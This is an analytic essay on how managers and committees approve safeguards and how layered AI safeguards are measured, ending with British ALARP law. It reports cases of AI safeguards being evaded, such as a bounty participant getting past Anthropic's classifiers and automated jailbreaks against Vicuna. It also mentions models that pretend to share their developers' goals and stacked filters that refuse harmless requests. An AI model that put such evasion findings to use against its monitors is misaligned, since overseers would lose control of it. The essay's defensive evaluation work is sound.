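The 28% figure may understate how many people considered the two decisions separately. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, note that only 11% of Rabin and Weizsäcker's paid subjects chose the pair that dominates. Apart from them and the 28%, everyone took both sure options or both gambles, which a person might do whether considering the decisions separately or together. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from their survey that about 89% of people consider decisions separately, but had to assume everyone has the same attitude to risk.

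Ellis and Freeman designed three experiments that don't need this assumption. Their subjects made five decisions, each with one or two parts, and divided a budget in each part. Only the total across the parts counted. In one experiment, 99 people divided money between risky assets, and in another, 102 people divided it between two strangers. In the third, people bought imaginary goods whose value in real money they knew. A person who brackets narrowly will divide a given budget the same way whether or not a second budget comes with it, while a person who brackets broadly will reach the same total however the researchers split the budget up.

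In one part of a decision about giving money to two strangers, subjects who bracketed narrowly divided $16 almost evenly, giving $7.75 and $8.25 on average. Those who bracketed broadly gave the first stranger $14 and the second $2. That split was unequal on its own, but in the other part they gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so each ended up with $14.

Some theories fit the data more easily because they allow a wider range of choices. After correcting for this, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects, broad bracketing 13% and a mixture of the two 6%. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less from the two-part decisions than broad bracketers.

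### Samuelson's bet and the timid manager

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Over a hundred tosses the expected gain is $5,000, and the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300.

Psychologists explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose losses count two and a half times as much. A single toss then scores 100 for the gain (half of 200) and −125 for the loss (half of 100, times 2.5), a total of −25, so the colleague refuses. Two tosses give a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200, which scores 100 + 50 − 125, or +25. The same person would therefore refuse both tosses when considering them one at a time but accept both when considering them together.

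Samuelson thought the colleague's mistake was to accept the series. He argued that if the colleague would refuse the bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the series, he should refuse the last toss, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. Moher and Koehler (2010), in *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*, point out that preferring the series to the single bet does not necessarily conflict with standard theory. A better test keeps the bets the same and changes only how they are presented. In one such experiment, described by Moher and Koehler, Gneezy and Potters gave people money in each of 12 rounds to invest in a favourable gamble. Those who had to fix their investment for three rounds at a time, and saw only the combined result, invested more than those who decided every round.

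Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo applied the idea to companies in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that managers refuse too many risks because they treat each project as unique and overlook that a company with many projects can expect its successes to make up for its failures. The same habit makes managers too optimistic about the projects they consider, because they forecast from the plan itself and neglect how similar plans turned out. The two mistakes partly offset each other, so a timid manager may approve a weak safeguard if the team proposing it has overestimated its effect. Kahneman and Lovallo relied on psychological research, which gives reason to suspect that managers behave this way but does not show how often they do.

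### What loss aversion predicts for safeguards

A safeguard differs from a coin toss because the company pays for it whatever happens, while the benefit is uncertain. Loss aversion predicts different choices depending on what the manager regards as a loss.

Suppose a safeguard costs 30 and has an even chance of preventing a harm of 100. On average it is worth 20 more than it costs, so it passes a cost-benefit test. A manager may see it as an investment that either gains 70 or wastes 30. If losses count two and a half times as much as gains, it scores 35 − 37.5, or −2.5, and the manager refuses. Two such safeguards against separate harms have a 25% chance of gaining 140, a 50% chance of gaining 40 and a 25% chance of wasting 60. The package scores +17.5, so a manager who considers them together accepts. Separate sign-off leads to bad refusals even though the benefits add up, because the manager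 gives losses extra weight instead of comparing costs with benefits.

The package helps because one safeguard may prevent a harm when the other doesn't. If the two always succeed or fail together, the pair either gains 140 or wastes 60, and scores −5. Bundling also helps little when harms are rare. Suppose each safeguard still costs 30 but has only a 1% chance of preventing a harm of 5,000, so its average value is again 20 more than its cost. One alone scores about −25, and ten independent ones together score about −207, or −21 each, because there is still a 90% chance that the company will never need any of them. Samuelson's bet is therefore a poor argument for bundling measures against catastrophes, which are the harms that worry AI developers most.

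The manager may instead put the cost and the prevented harm in separate mental accounts. The first safeguard's cost of 30 then counts as 75, against an expected benefit of 50. Two safeguards count as a cost of 150 against an expected benefit of 100, so the manager rejects them whether they are proposed together or separately.

Or the manager may see the harm as a loss too, in which case the extra weight given to losses applies to both sides and cancels out. Other habits then matter more. People often gamble to escape a sure loss, as 87% of Tversky and Kahneman's students did, and this favours refusing the safeguard. But Tversky and Kahneman also found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which favours approving safeguards against rare harms.

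The experiment closest to this last kind of choice is in Webb and Shu's *Is broad bracketing always better?* (2017). In it, 144 online subjects chose between a series of small gambles that could only lose money and a certain loss smaller than the series' expected loss. One series had 50 rounds, each with a 90% chance of losing 10 cents and a 10% chance of losing 50 cents, for an expected loss of $7. Subjects could instead lose $4 for certain. They refused the smaller certain loss 43% of the time when they read a description of such gambles, and 11% of the time when they saw a chart of the possible total losses. The losses were imaginary. They were also frequent and small, so the result fits everyday fraud or account theft much better than a single disaster.

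The wording of a proposal can also affect how people value it. Tversky and Kahneman's theory predicts that people will value cutting a risk from 1% to zero more than cutting it from 2% to 1%. They cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about an imaginary vaccine that halves the chance of catching a disease. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. A manager with the same preference would undervalue a filter that stops 30% of attacks of every kind and overvalue a measure that completely closes one route, even if attackers would move to another.

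### Doing the addition for people

Asking people to think about the whole decision has not helped much. In online follow-ups, Ellis and Freeman encouraged subjects to examine both parts of a decision. More subjects did so, but few additional subjects bracketed broadly, meaning that they considered the two parts together when choosing. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had looked at all the information they needed but didn't use it.

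Webb and Shu tried a different kind of reminder in a second study, with 291 people. Some saw a picture with a separate block of dots for each round of the gamble, to make the number of rounds obvious. Of these, 41% gambled on the pure losses, about the same as the 37% of people who gambled after only reading a description. Of those who saw the chart of total losses, 10% gambled.

Moher and Koehler found further limits. Students invested more when they saw three identical gambles on one screen than when they saw them one at a time. In a second group, the chance of winning varied between 30% and 37%, and this small difference made the effect disappear. Telling these students their combined earnings after each set of three made them invest less. In two more groups, students chose between a sure gain and a slightly better gamble, and presenting the choices together made no overall difference.

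Safeguards usually differ from one another far more than those gambles did, and managers usually have to say yes or no, so a safety review most resembles the conditions in which Moher and Koehler found no effect. But they never showed students the combined odds before the choice. Webb and Shu did, and so did Tversky and Kahneman when all 86 people chose correctly. Listing twelve safeguards on one page helps a review board about as much as showing three gambles on one screen. An estimate of the risk that remains with all twelve in place would be closer to the combined odds that worked.

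### When people approve too much

Narrow bracketing can also make people accept burdens too easily. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, paid online workers to decode strings of letters, a task they designed to become tiresome. Some workers chose between decoding 15 strings in total for one sum and 30 for a larger one. Others were told they had to decode 15 anyway and chose whether to do 15 more for extra pay. The workloads and payments were the same in both cases, and only the presentation differed.

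In one set of choices, workers who saw the totals wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional work. Those who saw only the extra 15 wanted $2.07, or 28% less. In the other set, the gap was 13%. The workers needed only to add 15 to 15 and add two small sums of money, so hard arithmetic can't explain the result.

Many safeguards impose a similar burden, because each adds a few alerts to a reviewer's day or one more step for a customer. A manager who judges safeguards one by one may approve more than staff or customers will tolerate, just as the workers undercharged for the second batch of strings.

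Surveys of what people would pay for public goods, such as cleaner lakes, suggest that separate judgement can also inflate estimates of benefits. When people value the parts of something separately, the total is often more than they would pay for the whole. Economists call this the part-whole effect, and Bateman and colleagues also found it in a 1997 experiment with ordinary goods that people could actually buy. If managers behaved this way, they might pay 5 for each of ten safeguards when asked separately but only 30 for all ten together. If they approved each safeguard separately, they would then spend 50 on a package they value at 30.

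Such a gap isn't always an error, because the safeguards may overlap. In a careful test, a person therefore values the first safeguard alone, and then the second assuming the first is already in place. These two values should add up to the value the person gives the pair, and if they total more, the person is being inconsistent.

Insurance experiments have sometimes found the reverse. *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks* describes one in which people spent 30% more on a single policy covering two risks, one likely and one unlikely, than on two separate policies. Schade and colleagues found a similar result in 2012 with 254 students who imagined insuring an inherited work of art against fire and theft, but the results of a 1979 study by Schoemaker and Kunreuther differed. Insurance resembles a safeguard more closely than a clean lake does, since the buyer pays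 a known amount for protection from an uncertain harm. Managers who approve safeguards separately may therefore not always be too generous.

Deciding separately is sometimes wiser, as Read and colleagues accept, and self-control is the usual example. A smoker who resolves to average five cigarettes a day over the year can smoke ten today and promise to make up for it later. A daily limit prevents this. Similarly, if a developer requires each release to meet the safety standard by itself, its managers can't excuse a weak release by pointing to the much stronger safeguards they plan for the next one.

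### Three reviewers and no safeguards

Committees can make bad decisions even if every member considers the separate choices together. The evidence for this comes from mathematical models of voting, which show that it can happen but not how often.

Suppose the expected harm is 100, and three reviewers are considering logging, an identity check and a slower rollout. Each measure stops 90% of the harm that reaches it and costs 10. With one measure in place, the remaining harm and the cost come to 20. With two they come to 21, with three to 30.1, and with none to 100. All three reviewers agree that one measure is best and that having none is by far the worst result. They disagree only about which one to choose, because each has slightly more confidence in a different measure. Ana prefers logging, Ben the identity check and Chloe the slower rollout. Each votes for the set of measures that he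 or she likes best:

| Reviewer | Logging | Identity check | Slower rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Fails 2–1 | Fails 2–1 | Fails 2–1 |

The company ends up with no safeguards, which all three reviewers rank last. Ana voted against the identity check because she wrongly assumed that logging would pass, which would have made a second measure not worth adding. Ben and Chloe made the same kind of mistake.

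Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker showed in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998) that when people vote on several questions at once, the winning combination can be one that nobody voted for. In *A Problem with Referendums* (2000), Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou traced the worst results to voters whose opinion on one question depends on the answers to others. Overlapping safeguards create this dependence because the value of adding one depends on which others are approved.

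The reviewers could avoid the result by voting on one measure at a time and announcing each outcome before the next vote. If nothing has passed when they reach the last measure, all three will support it, because any one measure is far better than none. The order of voting may then decide which measure the company gets, which gives some power to whoever sets the agenda. Alternatively, the chair could read out the final list and ask whether everyone would prefer some other set, and in this case all three would say yes.

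### Trading votes for a package

A vote on a whole package prevents that accident but lets members trade support, which political scientists call logrolling. Sometimes the trade does good. Suppose three departments each propose a measure that gives the proposing department a benefit of 12 but imposes a loss of 3 on every department, including itself. Each measure is worth having because its benefit of 12 exceeds the total loss of 9. But each fails 2–1 in a separate vote because the other two departments lose 3 and gain nothing. A package of all three leaves every department 3 better off and passes unanimously.

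Now suppose each measure brings only 8 to the department that proposes it. None is worth its total cost of 9, and separate votes rightly reject all three. But two department heads can agree to support each other's measures. Each then gains 8 and pays 6, while the third pays 6 and gains nothing. Both measures pass 2–1, although together they cost 18 and bring only 16.

Members may not need a deal to pass the weak measures if the package also contains something they all want. Suppose a strong safeguard would leave every department 10 better off after its cost, and attaching the three weak measures would reduce that gain to 9. If the only alternative is to adopt nothing, all three heads vote for the package, even though each department would be better off with the strong safeguard alone.

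Letting members propose to strike out single items can solve this. Removing a weak measure saves 3 for each of the two departments that don't benefit from it, so they outvote the one that does. Members can repeat this until only the strong safeguard remains. But if two heads have agreed to protect each other's measures, they will vote down any proposal to remove either. Their departments then end up 12 better off each and the third only 4, for a total of 28 instead of the 30 from the strong safeguard alone.

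## Measuring what several safeguards achieve together

A committee that wants to remove a weak measure from a package needs to know how much it adds to the others. The examples so far have given that number, but a real developer has to estimate it, usually starting from tests of each safeguard alone.

Developers use several safeguards because none is reliable enough by itself. Engineers call this defence in depth and often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks together miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same calculation to ten such safeguards, which would all fail together once in ten billion cases. But if the ten always failed in the same cases, they would fail together 10% of the time,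 and nine of them would add no protection.

### Misses with a shared cause

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail together for the same reason. Two classifiers trained on the same examples, for instance, might both miss a harmful request in a language missing from those examples. Nuclear engineers did much of the early work on this problem. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guidance on modelling it to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

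The simplest model has a single parameter, the beta factor, which is the share of a layer's failures that come from events affecting the whole group. If each layer misses a fraction p of attacks and a share β of those misses has a common cause, two layers together miss about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 10% and β at 20%, both layers miss the same 2% of cases, and each misses another 8% independently. The pair therefore misses 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%, which is more than two and a half times the 1% given by multiplying the two miss rates. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β and for a third layer.

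| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers miss | Three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

With a β of 20%, a third layer helps only a little, and no number of further layers can bring the misses below 2%. Halving the shared causes would help more. Two layers with a β of 10% miss 1.8%, less than three layers with a β of 20%.

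*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) notes that the beta factor is still the default model in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems. It gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher ones where the parts share their surroundings, design or maintenance. In a scoring method from *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), engineers grade a nuclear control system in eight categories. The best grade in every category gives a beta factor of 0.1%, and the worst gives 30%. AI developers have little reason to borrow these values, because the values describe hardware faults, while someone attacking an AI system may be looking for a weakness that its safeguards share.

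### Whether AI safeguards fail together

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models behave safely against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train models: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. These three have almost all their weaknesses in common. For example, any of them might fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. Dung and Mai reasoned from published work rather than experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory.

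In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different gates miss the same actions. The gates check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 560 actions that a gate ought to block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would get past both, but 5.2% did. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 46%. The rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

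Using judges from different companies helped little, since their misses overlapped about as much as those of judges from one company. Combining rules with judges seems to have helped more. Still, Yang had too little data to establish that the two kinds of gate fail independently, and nobody was adapting attacks to them. Even if the rules do fail independently of the judges, they can still perform poorly. They missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud services and infrastructure, which they weren't written to cover.

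Yang also found that extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth in tests of that layer alone. With three judges also in place, the extra rules caught nothing new, because the judges already caught those actions. A team proposing the rules could truthfully report a 20% reduction in misses, even though the rules did not improve the full system.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They use a general formula for how often two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ both fail:

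p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1% plus 9% times ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the rate from 1% to 5.5%.

An automated attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six of the safeguards separately, and the best one reduced this to 65%. The separate results implied that all six together would reduce it to 47%, but they reduced it only to 57%. The improvement over the best single safeguard was less than half of what was expected.

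The safeguards may miss the same requests because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, not because the safeguards share a flaw. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same attack on the model with no safeguards, it tended to succeed on the same requests each time, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards clearly overlapped more than that. The reason for the overlap hardly matters for estimating residual risk, because the joint misses are equally common either way, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. If the model itself answers certain requests too readily, retraining it may achieve more than swapping one filter for another.

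### What separate and joint tests reveal

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains why developers test safeguards both individually and together. A test of one safeguard measures, for example, the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. It can reveal a problem early and show engineers which component is at fault and what to fix. A joint test gives a better idea of how the system will behave in use, and can expose faults even when every component works properly.

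*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype model guarded by two classifiers, one checking requests and one checking answers. One participant seemed to have found a general way past them. The classifier checking answers had flagged the harmful answer, and would have passed a test by itself, but the surrounding software went on sending up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the flag.

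Testing safeguards together is just as important for measuring how often they block harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each of their seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60 of them. The full system refused 83, including 23 that had passed every safeguard when tested alone. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which can affect how the model and the other safeguards respond.

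The strongest of the seven safeguards, a classifier that checks both requests and answers, let through 3% of attacks by itself and refused 26 of the harmless prompts. All seven together let through 2% of attacks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and refused 83 of the harmless prompts. A board that asked only whether the package stopped attacks would have approved all seven, even though the other six added almost no security and more than tripled the refusals. A different kind of attack got past the classifier 19% of the time, so a board might still want a second layer if it could find one that worked better than the other six.

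Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. One of Yang's judges often referred an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. The lower figure is right only if somebody reviews the referrals in time, and the test did not include any reviewers.

The Frontier Model Forum lists in-house teams, specialist firms, outside researchers and public bounties as ways to test safeguards together. Developers often give testers at least as much access as a real attacker would have, so that the estimates err on the side of caution. Some developers have begun to estimate residual risk from the results. They combine the effort needed to get round the safeguards with experts' guesses about how many people would try and how hard, then vary each input to see which affects the estimate most. The estimate can be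 used as evidence in a safety case, but its reliability depends on its assumption about how far the safeguards overlap.

### Removal tests and factorial trials

A removal test, which AI researchers call an ablation, takes one component out of the full system and measures how much worse the system does. The difference is the component's added-last benefit. Researchers can also start with a bare system and add components in turn, as Sharma and colleagues did with a sample of the outsiders' attacks. About 16% of these attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% after safety training. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

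The answer classifier's 1.5 percentage points are what it added after all the other safeguards, so they don't measure its effect on its own. If Sharma and colleagues had installed it before the request classifier, it might have accounted for much of the fall from 14% to 2%. The sample was also unusual because many participants had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, which probably explains why even the untrained model gave harmful answers so rarely.

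A factorial trial avoids the problem of order by testing every combination. Two measures, A and B, need four groups of trials: one with neither measure, one with A, one with B and one with both. If y is the rate at which attacks succeed in each group, the interaction is

y(A) + y(B) − y(neither) − y(both)

A positive interaction means that the measures achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they achieve less. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time with neither measure, 18% with either one and 16.2% with both. The interaction is −0.2 points, so the benefits are slightly sub-additive. Suppose instead that an attacker has two routes and each measure blocks one, so attacks succeed 20% of the time with neither measure or only one, and 0% with both. The interaction is +20 points. Adding either measure alone to the bare system would show no benefit,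 while removing either from the full system would make that measure appear responsible for all 20 points. All four groups are needed to show that the benefit comes only from using both measures together.

Cunningham and colleagues used this layout on a small scale when they trained a new detector. They tried two changes to the training method, separately and together. Each change reduced successful attacks, and the two together reduced them most.

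Factorial trials use data efficiently, since every attempt provides evidence about every measure. Interactions are harder to estimate precisely than average effects. In a two-by-two trial, the margin of error for the interaction is twice that for a measure's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many attempts. The number of groups also doubles with each added measure. Five measures have 32 combinations, although statisticians can choose a balanced set of 16 that still allows them to estimate the effect of each measure and each pair. This shortcut assumes that no three measures have a combined effect beyond their individual and pairwise effects, which would be wrong for an attacker with three routes.

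### Why small improvements fail their trials

Suppose harmful requests succeed 20% of the time, and each of five measures would cut the success rate by a tenth, regardless of which others are in place. A developer compares 400 attempts with one measure in place to 400 attempts without it, and will adopt the measure only if the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The measure lowers the rate from 20% to 18%. With groups of this size, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so the observed fall must be at least 5.4 points to count as significant. The trial will therefore detect the real 2-point fall only about 11% of the time. All five measures together lower the rate to 11.8% (20% × 0.9⁵), and a trial of the same size detects that fall about 89% of the time.

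If the developer runs a separate trial for each measure, there is a 56% chance that none of the five passes. A rule that requires proof for every measure therefore works much like a materiality threshold, even if nobody meant to set one. Any measure that does pass will look much more effective than it is, because to pass, its measured effect must be nearly three times its real one.

The joint trial, however, can't show which parts work. If one of the five measures does nothing, the other four lower the rate to 13.1%, and the trial still detects an improvement about 75% of the time. The useless measure will usually be adopted with the rest unless somebody tests it separately.

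A larger trial could detect the single measure's effect, but it would need about 6,000 attempts in each group to do so 80% of the time. Collecting that many is realistic for automated attacks, since one of Sharma and colleagues' test sets had 5,681 of them. It is much less realistic for skilled human attackers, and impossible for disasters that have never happened.

A better trial design can detect more with the same number of attempts. Testing five measures in separate trials of 800 attempts each takes 4,000 attempts. If the developer instead uses all 4,000 in one factorial trial, with each measure switched on in half the attempts, the chance of detecting any given measure's effect rises from 11% to about 30%. Pairing attempts that use the same harmful request also helps. Alotaibi and Ahmed had 300 attempts with one of their safeguards and 300 without it, paired in this way. In 43 pairs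 the attack succeeded only without the safeguard, and in 15 it succeeded only with it. If the safeguard had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. Comparing the two success rates without pairing would have put that probability at about 1 in 100.

The developer could also stop requiring proof that every measure works. A measure that takes few resources and has a plausible effect can be worth adopting for its expected benefit, even though one trial can't confirm that effect. After a package passes a joint test, the developer can reserve removal tests for the measures that take the most resources.

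### A cheap screen before a costly classifier

Anthropic's pairing of a cheap screen with a costlier classifier is called a classifier cascade. The company reached this design in stages. The prototype that outsiders attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have used it commercially. Sharma and colleagues then retrained and retuned the classifiers to produce the version that added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system of that kind with three later designs:

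| Design | Computing added (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the screen | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

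The two-stage cascade blocks a request only if the screen flags it and the second classifier then flags it too, whereas any layer of an ordinary stack can block a request by itself. The multiplication rule for defence in depth therefore doesn't apply to the cascade's miss rate. If each stage independently missed 10% of attacks, an ordinary stack would miss 1% but a cascade would miss 19%. The cascade would wrongly refuse fewer harmless requests than an ordinary stack, because both stages would have to flag a request by mistake.

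The screen therefore has to be very sensitive, and it can be, because a false alarm only sends a harmless request to the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set their screen to flag nearly all the attacks in their test data, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. It cost roughly a third as much to run as the second classifier. Running the screen on all traffic and the second classifier on a tenth of it costs about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) as much as running the second classifier on everything.

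The saving in the table is larger, from 150 to 27.8, because Anthropic also switched to a newer model for the second stage. That change alone cut computing to a third. Anyone who compared only the two complete systems would attribute the whole saving to the cascade.

In the last design, a probe replaced the screen. A probe is a simple formula used to look for signs of harm in the internal signals a model produces while writing its answer. The model computes these signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's score with the classifier's. In separate tests on past attacks, a probe and a small classifier worked better together than two classifiers did, and their errors were less alike. This agrees with Yang's finding that different kinds of gate combine well.

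Alotaibi and Ahmed had much less success with probes: theirs stopped none of the 100 attacks that an automated search had adapted to get past safeguards on Vicuna. Their probes were simpler and their model far weaker, but the testing method probably mattered too, since a fixed set of old attacks can make a detector look stronger than it would be against someone trying to defeat it. Anthropic later had people attack its complete system for an estimated 1,736 hours.

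Those attacks provide weaker evidence than the table suggests. The robustness figures are based on 13 serious weaknesses found in 695,000 attempts on the first design and one in 198,000 attempts on the last. If the two designs were equally robust and the attempts independent, a result at least this favourable to the last one would still occur about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards partway through the work, and experts outside the bounty programme found general ways past the two-stage cascade. The evidence that computing fell is much stronger. The final step cut it to an eighth but added about 14 refusals per 100,000 requests.

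### Five hospital practices tested together

Hospitals have measured the real-world effect of care bundles, which are short lists of practices that staff follow together for every patient. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a Michigan programme to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins. Staff in intensive care units washed their hands, covered the patient with sterile drapes, cleaned the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoided the groin where possible and took out catheters that patients no longer needed. Across 103 units, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

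The programme had no control group, and it also included checklists and efforts to improve how staff worked together. Infections also fell during a later English programme based on it, but rates had already been falling in hospitals that had not yet joined. The Michigan results can't show how much of the improvement came from the bundle, let alone from any one of the five practices. This hardly mattered to the hospitals, because soap and antiseptic cost very little compared with treating an infection. An AI developer whose package includes monitoring that adds 20% to computing has a much stronger reason to find out what the monitoring contributes.

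## The British test: risk as low as reasonably practicable

A developer that knows what each safeguard contributes still has to decide how much to give up for it. British law sets a general standard for dangerous work in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually talk about reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP, and regulators treat the two phrases as the same test. Inspectors apply it both to single precautions and to whole plants, and the results can differ.

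### Risk against sacrifice

In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner could reasonably have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could refuse the work only by showing that the two were grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still bases its guidance on this judgment.

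The gross disproportion test is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. An ordinary test would reject a measure that costs £2 for every £1 of harm it avoids, but ALARP may require a company to adopt it. The disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to benefit that a company must accept, and neither the courts nor HSE has fixed a number for it. The usual figures come from evidence that John Locke, a former head of HSE, gave in the 1980s to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and around ten for higher risks to the public. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) repeats these figures in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide it issued to its inspectors in October 2025.

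HSE limits which costs a company may count against a safety measure. The company can't argue that it is unable to afford the measure, and it must subtract any savings the measure brings. It can include lost production, but not costs that fall on other people. If a regulator applied this rule to a misuse classifier, the developer could count its computing costs and lost customers, but not the working days lost by a biologist whose harmless request the classifier refused. ALARP would then favour safeguards whose costs fall mainly on users.

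The test also has a weaker legal footing than its long use suggests. The UK's highest court called it an "unjustified gloss" in 2011 (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). HSE and ONR still apply it.

### Good practice and the three regions

Most decisions don't involve a calculation. Inspectors usually compare what a company does with relevant good practice, meaning the approved codes, official guidance, technical standards and established habits that a regulator accepts as enough for a given hazard. A company that follows them doesn't normally have to work out costs and residual risk, because whoever set the practice has already considered both. The practice only has to be good enough, and ONR tells its inspectors not to demand the best practice found anywhere. The law doesn't require companies to follow good practice, a point ONR stressed again in a new policy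 described by Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. A company may do something else if it can show that the risk is still ALARP.

Good practice is often a ready-made package of controls for a familiar hazard, but it helps much less with an unfamiliar one. HSE warns that good-practice documents may not cover a particular combination of hazards. When the circumstances are new or the risk is high, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point and expects a more detailed argument.

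Regulators also sort risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk is too high even for people used to very dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing. A broadly acceptable risk is comparable to the risk of crossing a road or taking a train. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and society is willing to live with them for the sake of some benefit. For nuclear sites, ONR has nine numerical targets, each with an upper level above which risks are unacceptable and a lower level below which they are broadly acceptable.

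The region a risk falls in doesn't determine whether it is ALARP. An old plant may have every reasonably practicable precaution and still be unacceptably dangerous, while a very safe plant may lack a cheap improvement that its owner has a legal duty to make. ONR usually won't press for that improvement once the risk is broadly acceptable. British regulators consider both whether the whole package of measures is sufficient and whether each further measure is worth adopting.

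### The next measure and the full picture

The Office for Nuclear Regulation reduces the ALARP test to two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do that? People naturally answer these one measure at a time. The Health and Safety Executive also tells companies to compare each option with the present situation, which gives the benefit of adding that option before any of the others. If companies did nothing else, ALARP would have the same faults as any other method of approving measures separately.

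But HSE also wants companies to consider the "full picture". It warns them against looking at hazards in isolation, one period at a time, or one location at a time. They should still check individual locations afterwards, because a control that costs too much across a whole system may be reasonable at the most dangerous locations.

Where several options pass, the company must adopt "the option, or combination of options" that leaves the lowest residual risk, provided the cost isn't grossly disproportionate. It can't choose a less protective option just because it's much cheaper. ONR expects an operator to start with the safest option and to document everything it considered, including partial options and combinations. For example, an operator that can't bring an old building up to modern standards may be able to do part of the work, or install something simple now while it builds something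 better.

An operator who starts with the safest option sees the complete set of measures before removing any, so measures that depend on each other have a chance of being kept. It is less clear how to judge the cost of a combination. The operator could compare the total cost with the total benefit, or ask what each measure adds to the rest. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors of major hazards to compare every option and every combination with the same baseline. That makes the comparisons consistent but doesn't show how much a measure adds once another is in place.

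### What an explosion is worth preventing

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. For each kind of harm, HSE multiplies the number of people harmed by a money value from 2003, by the yearly chance of an explosion and by 25.

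| Harm | People | Value for each person | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

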